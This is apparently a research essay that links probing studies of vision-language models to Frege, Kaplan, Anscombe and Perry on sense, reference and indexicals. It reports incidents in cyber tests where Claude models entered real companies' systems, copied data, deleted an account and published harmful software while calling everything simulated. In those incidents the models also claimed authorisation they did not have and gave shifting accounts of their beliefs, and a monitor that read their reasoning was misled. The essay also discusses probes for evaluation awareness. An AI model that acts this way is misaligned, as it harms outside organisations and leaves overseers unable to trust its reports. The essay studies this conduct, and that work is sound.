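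| Written description, using only the language model that the system was built on | 47.4 | 65.1 | 46.4 |

Random vectors of the same length, vectors with shuffled position labels and vectors at right angles to the relevant ones all had much weaker effects. Song and colleagues also traced the information back to the picture by replacing the image's activations with those from a picture in which the objects had changed places. This shifted the position information at the objects' names and reversed 51 to 69 per cent of answers, averaged over all layers.

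To find a separate direction for the roles, they subtracted each object's activation as the reference object from its activation as the target and averaged the differences. They used one wording that mentions the target first and another that mentions it second, so the direction does not simply encode word order. Pushing the two objects' activations the wrong way along this direction reduced the models' preference for the correct answer more than pushing along random directions orthogonal to it.

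Steering the models the right way along a direction estimated from coloured shapes, without any retraining, made their answers about photographs, or about written descriptions of them, more consistent when the roles were swapped. Consistency improved in all nine combinations of model and input on two of the three sets of photographs, and in seven on the third. The largest improvement was from 48.3 to 66.1 per cent. Most of the gains were much smaller, but they are good evidence that the direction is not specific to the artificial pictures.

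### Has anyone found Frege's senses?

Denis Paperno, one of the three researchers, compared these results with Frege's theory in a workshop talk. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but have different senses, or ways of presenting it. *Frege in the (Residual) Stream* (Paperno, 2026) treats the position vector as a property of the referent, because it changes when the objects move and stays the same when the roles change. It treats the role direction as part of the sense, because it depends on the description and not on where the objects are. Researchers can read and change the two separately, so Paperno concludes that Frege's distinction between sense and reference has now been tested experimentally.

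The experiment separates information about the scene from information about the question, but identifying these with sense and reference is less secure. Both questions contain the descriptions "the red circle" and "the blue square", and for Frege each description has the same sense in both questions. The questions differ only in how they combine the descriptions. Replacing "the morning star" with "the evening star" in an ordinary sentence also cannot make a true sentence false, whereas swapping the roles reverses the right answer. A role is therefore at most one component of the sense of the whole question, not a second way of presenting the circle. Paperno calls it only a "structural component".

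The position vector has a similar limitation. Any object on the left gets roughly the same vector, because the calculation removes what is specific to red circles or blue squares. The vector represents only where an object is, so the model must combine it with something else to represent which object is there.

To look for Fregean senses, researchers would have to describe one object in two ways. Song and colleagues always gave both the colour and the shape. A new experiment could ask about "the circle" in one question and "the red shape" in another, using a picture in which the red circle is the only circle and the only red shape. If the position vectors were the same but other parts of the activations differed, those parts would be candidates for the two senses. Intervening on them would then have to change how the model handles the description without changing which object its answer is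 about.

Paperno proposes a related experiment on how models choose their descriptions. The model completes a sentence such as "The blue square is to the right of", where the object to be mentioned is always the same red circle and only a third object changes. If the third object is not a circle, "the circle" is enough, but if it is a circle of another colour, the model has to write "the red circle". Researchers would track the layers at which the circle's position and the choice of words can be decoded. Classical computer programs for this task choose the object first, then the properties that single it out, and finally the words. A neural network might choose all of these together, or produce a likely phrase that happens to fit an object.

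This remains a proposal, and Paperno notes that it depends on whether the third object affects the models' wording. It could show whether a network selects an object before it selects a description, but not that a network can accept something about the circle under one description and reject it under the other, which opacity requires.

Paperno also speculates that training on images improves how models represent objects even in text. The vision-language models usually did better on written descriptions than the language models they were built on, but they had also received more training, so the images may not be the reason. The detailed experiments covered only three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and four relations (left, right, above and below), and larger models may work differently.

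### Relational reports before notional ones

A relational report requires a real thing and a link between it and the believer. Greg fails the first requirement, because the researchers' program invented him by drawing a name, a country, an occupation and a food at random. However well the probes work, there is no real person whom the model represents as living in Italy. The markers may well work the same way when a model reads a newspaper article about a real nurse, and then the article could link the model to the nurse. Chalmers considers it a tricky question whether language models' attitudes are about words or about the world.

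The red circle does exist, if only as a shape in an image. Moving it changes the model's state, and changing that state changes the answer, which is close to the causal link that Kaplan illustrated with photographs. The evidence therefore supports saying, of the red circle, that the model represents it as left of the square. On this relational reading, any other term for the circle can replace "the red circle". If the program drew the circle first, we can correctly call it "the first shape that the program drew", even though the model has no information about the order of drawing.

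An entry in a thought log could use this freedom by outlining the circle in the picture instead of describing it, and adding "represented as being on the left". For a text about a real person, it could highlight every mention that shares a marker. The reader would learn which thing the state is about without being told how the model thinks of it.

Such a log would not always be enough to predict behaviour. Suppose an operator tells a robot controlled by the model not to touch "the first shape that the program drew". The log may correctly record the location that the robot assigns to that shape, yet the robot may touch it because the model has no information about which shape the instruction refers to. To predict that mistake, the operator needs a notional report, which requires testing the model with the description used in the instruction.

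## A real company taken for a simulated target

In 2026 several Claude models made a mistake much like the robot's. Anthropic was testing their ability to attack computer systems and had told them they had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access, and they entered real organisations' systems, which they treated as part of the exercise. Whether they knew what they were doing depends partly on how we describe what they did.

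### Four incidents and three reports

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents. Each occurred during a test that gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to find a piece of information hidden on a target machine.

Claude Opus 4.7's target was a fictional company. It failed to find the information it was looking for there, then came across a real company with almost the same name, entered that company's system, copied user data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository and later entered a security vendor's database, while repeatedly stating that the internet around it was simulated. An unreleased research model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet, broke into an outside organisation's system, and stopped after recognising the name of a real company.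 An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had already tried to abandon its task, mistook a third party's machines for part of the exercise, although it never called them simulated.

The table gives three possible reports about the first three models, each on the relational reading (which thing the report is about) and the notional reading (how the model thought of that thing).

| Report | Relational reading | Notional reading |
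|---|---|---|
| It knew it was entering that system | True of all three | True if "that system" stands for the address it was using |
| It knew it was entering a real company's system | True of all three | True of Opus 4.7, true of the research model only near the end, doubtful for Mythos 5 |
| It intended to harm a real company | Depends on what counts as harm | No evidence for any of them |

The two readings differ for the second report but hardly differ for the first, because "that system" points to a system without describing it. If a model knowingly entered a system, and the system belonged to a real company, the relational version of the second report is true even if the model thought the company was invented. The notional version is true only if the model knew the company was real. When Anthropic replayed the incident and asked Opus 4.7 whether the company was real, it answered yes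 89 per cent of the time. Its mistake was to treat two companies with similar names as one target, which is nearly the reverse of Ralph's mistake.

### Intended under one description

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that he is sawing Smith's plank. Donald Davidson developed the idea, arguing that the man performs only one action, which we can describe in both ways.

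Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. On the relational reading, he intended to marry his mother, because she was the woman he intended to marry. On the notional reading he did not, because he did not know she was his mother. He married his mother whatever he believed, and Mythos 5 likewise entered a real company's database whatever it believed. It intended to enter that database, but if it took the database for part of a simulation, then on the notional reading it did not intend to enter a real company's database.

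The report about harm is more complicated because the relational reading lets us substitute only for "a real company", not for "harm". Opus 4.7 intended to delete an account, and the account belonged to a real company's system. Deleting it did harm, but a model that believes a company has agreed to a test attack may not intend the deletion as harm. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

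A relational report also needs a link between the model and the particular company. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Mythos 5 did not know the security vendor existed when the model published the software. At that point it could not intend to harm that vendor in particular, just as Ralph, on Kaplan's account, could not suspect the shortest spy in particular. The model acquired the link later, when it entered the vendor's database.

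### Evidence the models discounted

In that first account, from July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the systems were part of the exercise, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it revised this view and regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

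Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its incident in isolation, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because Anthropic asked the copies directly and did not show them the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. Even a careful reasoner who had read that statement would need stronger evidence to conclude that the systems were real.

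An intervention gives better evidence. Anthropic reran the episode from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software, adding signs that the internet was real. In 88 per cent of these reruns, the model said that its target might be real, compared with about 11 per cent without the added signs. But it still acted outside the test environment about 45 per cent of the time in either case. If the model had proceeded only because it believed everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it proceed less often. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22 per cent of reruns.

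The model's answers about its beliefs were also unstable. In one exchange it put the probability that its target was real at 5 per cent. Asked why it was continuing, it called that estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. In 56 per cent of the cases where it admitted some possibility of real harm, the same challenge led it to claim certainty that everything was simulated. The challenge led it to stop or limit its actions in only 7 per cent. It acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27 per cent against 13) when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read.

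Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders to produce text descriptions of the model's activations. Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the descriptions indicated that something was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the descriptions can contain made-up details. The word "real" is also ambiguous. A description of a "real" payment page loading might mean that the page belongs to an actual company, or only that it works as a payment page should, which could also be true in a simulation.

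The notional report that Mythos 5 believed its target was simulated may therefore be true, but it would not excuse what the model did. Recklessness does not require believing that a target is real, only recognising that it might be and carrying on without good reason. Oedipus is open to a milder version of this criticism. He did not intend to kill his father or marry his mother, but an oracle had warned him that he would do both, and a drunken guest had told him that he was not his father's son. He therefore had reason to be more careful about killing an older man or marrying a widow.

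The experiments on Opus 4.7 show that its actions were guided by the description "a target I am authorised to attack", not "a simulated target". Without any changes, it acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of reruns. Adding a record that showed an established business left the figure at about 67 per cent, unsurprisingly, since the model already thought the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23 per cent, and in most of those reruns the model only read, without changing anything. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 claimed 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised, but when Anthropic asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had. It could have worked this out earlier, but it raised the question in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of reruns.

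Describing the environment as real had a large effect on whether the research model backed down. In reruns from the point where it had originally stopped, it backed down 5.5 per cent of the time. It always backed down when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and never when the inserted statement was that the environment was simulated.

A supervisor who accepts a model's description of its target can make the same mistake as the model. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it saw only the actions and their results, but only about 1 per cent when it also saw the model's reasoning, which led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

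Anthropic later built a simulated version of the scenario, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs and two newer models did so in about a third. All the models did this only when they had described the situation as fake in some way, which this time was correct. These runs involved no real company that a relational report could be about, although the models may have thought of their targets much as Mythos 5 had during the incident.

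### Perry's shopper

The models in the incidents were right that they were being tested but wrong about the systems they entered. "This is a test" was true if "this" referred to the exercise and false if it referred to the outside systems.

The philosopher John Perry showed in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) why such words matter. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Eventually Perry realised the sugar was coming from his own trolley, and he stopped to deal with the sack.

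Before this, he already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Since he was that shopper, he even believed it of himself on the relational reading. He lacked the belief he would express as "I am making a mess", and only that belief made him stop. No description can replace "I". If he had believed that John Perry was making a mess, he would still have needed to believe "I am John Perry" before he acted. Perry makes a similar point about "now" with a professor who knows all along that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up to go only on realising that it starts now.

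Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its software in the real repository would be a real and unacceptable attack. It then decided that the repository in front of it was simulated. Its general belief was correct, but to act on that belief, the model also needed to believe "this is the real repository".

"This is a test" works the same way. Suppose a model has learned that question 212 of a benchmark is a test question, and then receives question 212 without recognising it. On the relational reading, the model believes of this prompt that it is a test question. But it would have no reason to behave differently, because it does not think "this is a test". The same can happen with any description of the prompt, since the model can fail to realise that the description fits the prompt it is answering.

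A model could recognise that a question comes from a test without believing "I am being tested". For example, a teacher might paste an exam question into a chat to check the wording, and the model could correctly conclude that nobody is testing it.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers would like to measure it without asking the model, because asking suggests a test. Waiting for the model to bring up testing unprompted is also unreliable. When Britain's AI Security Institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 12.5 per cent of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested spontaneously less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3 per cent against 11.0).

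Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, therefore built linear probes for Llama 3.3 70B. They subtracted the average activation for "deployment" examples, meaning ordinary use, from the average for "test" examples. In one set of examples, the model answered yes or no to questions about whether it was being evaluated. The probe built from these examples reached an AUROC of 0.816 (0.5 is chance) on separate prompts, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for a count of special characters. It also classified most prompts from three of four sets of deception tests as test-like. The researchers took this to suggest that such tests look "artificial or inauthentic" to models. But a prompt can look artificial without being a test, and the probe also classified real users' maths questions as test-like when they resembled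 benchmark questions.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used the same kind of probe and reported that the probe's scores rise with model size. Both studies scored their probes on a collection whose "test" items are artificial multiple-choice questions and whose "deployment" items are real users' requests. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found that a simple classifier separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993 just by counting words such as "choices" and "write". A high score on this collection therefore gives little reason to describe what a probe detects as "a test" rather than "a multiple-choice question".

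Noël also wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, and built a probe from each of the 36 combinations. The tasks were identical. Across four Qwen 2.5 models, the correlation between the probe's score and model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending only on the wording. Two probes built from the same wording but different tasks pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means identical), while probes built from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37. If all the wordings had identified a single representation of being tested, we would expect the directions to agree much better. The earlier finding about size still held after the one correction Noël could apply, which was for choosing the best layer after seeing the scores.

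This also weakens the case for matched prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, but only one mentions a test or benchmark. Matching removes differences in layout, but the probe may still detect the mention of a test.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the source of a prompt from its format. Probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from users' chat messages. Balanced training adds chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions and conversational lines taken from a benchmark. The table shows how often probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified each kind of prompt as a test.

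| Prompts | Usual training (%) | Balanced training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Users' messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Conversational lines from a benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The probe trained in the usual way clearly detected the format. Devbunova concludes that balanced training recovers the evaluation context, but the last row makes this doubtful. The conversational prompts are the opening lines of dialogues from one benchmark, and such lines give a model little reason to think that anyone is testing it. The probe may have learned to recognise the benchmark's style, which would be enough for a perfect score because the held-out prompts came from the same benchmark.

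Some researchers define evaluation awareness to include a model's belief that its situation is artificial. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) count remarks about a "sandbox" or an "artificial scenario" in a model's written reasoning as evaluation awareness. A probe trained on such labels could not be expected to distinguish the belief that a situation is artificial from the belief that it is an evaluation.

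In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain a better label. They trained Qwen 3.5 27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models called X100, which add § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of evaluation from the model's reasoning. When the prompt told the model that it was an X100, the kind of first-person identification that Perry's shopper lacked, the model added § to 99.7 per cent of its answers to one set of exam questions and 5 per cent of those to a set of harmful requests.

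The sign depends on more than format. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the rate on the exam questions to 0.1 per cent, and telling it that it was being evaluated raised the rate on the harmful requests to 94.3 per cent. Without such statements, the sign tended to appear where the original model had remarked that a question looked like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but was slightly *less* common where that model had remarked that the user might be testing it (−0.09). So in ordinary use, the sign is better evidence for "this is a test question" than for "I am being tested".

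The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations, using probes built on the original model. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. It reached 0.85 on reasoning puzzles, but there the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. On two sets designed to study evaluation awareness, the probe was close to chance, at 0.51 and 0.53. Activation oracles did no better overall, with a median of 0.632. Retraining may have changed the activations in ways that made the probes less accurate, so the original model might still represent evaluation in a form that the probes would detect.

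Perry's example suggests a further control, in which a researcher gives a model a test to take and separately shows it a transcript of another model taking the same test. Both prompts would contain the same artificial-looking text, but the model should conclude "I am being tested" only when it has to answer. A probe that responded equally to both prompts would detect a test but wouldn't show whether the model thinks it is the one being tested.
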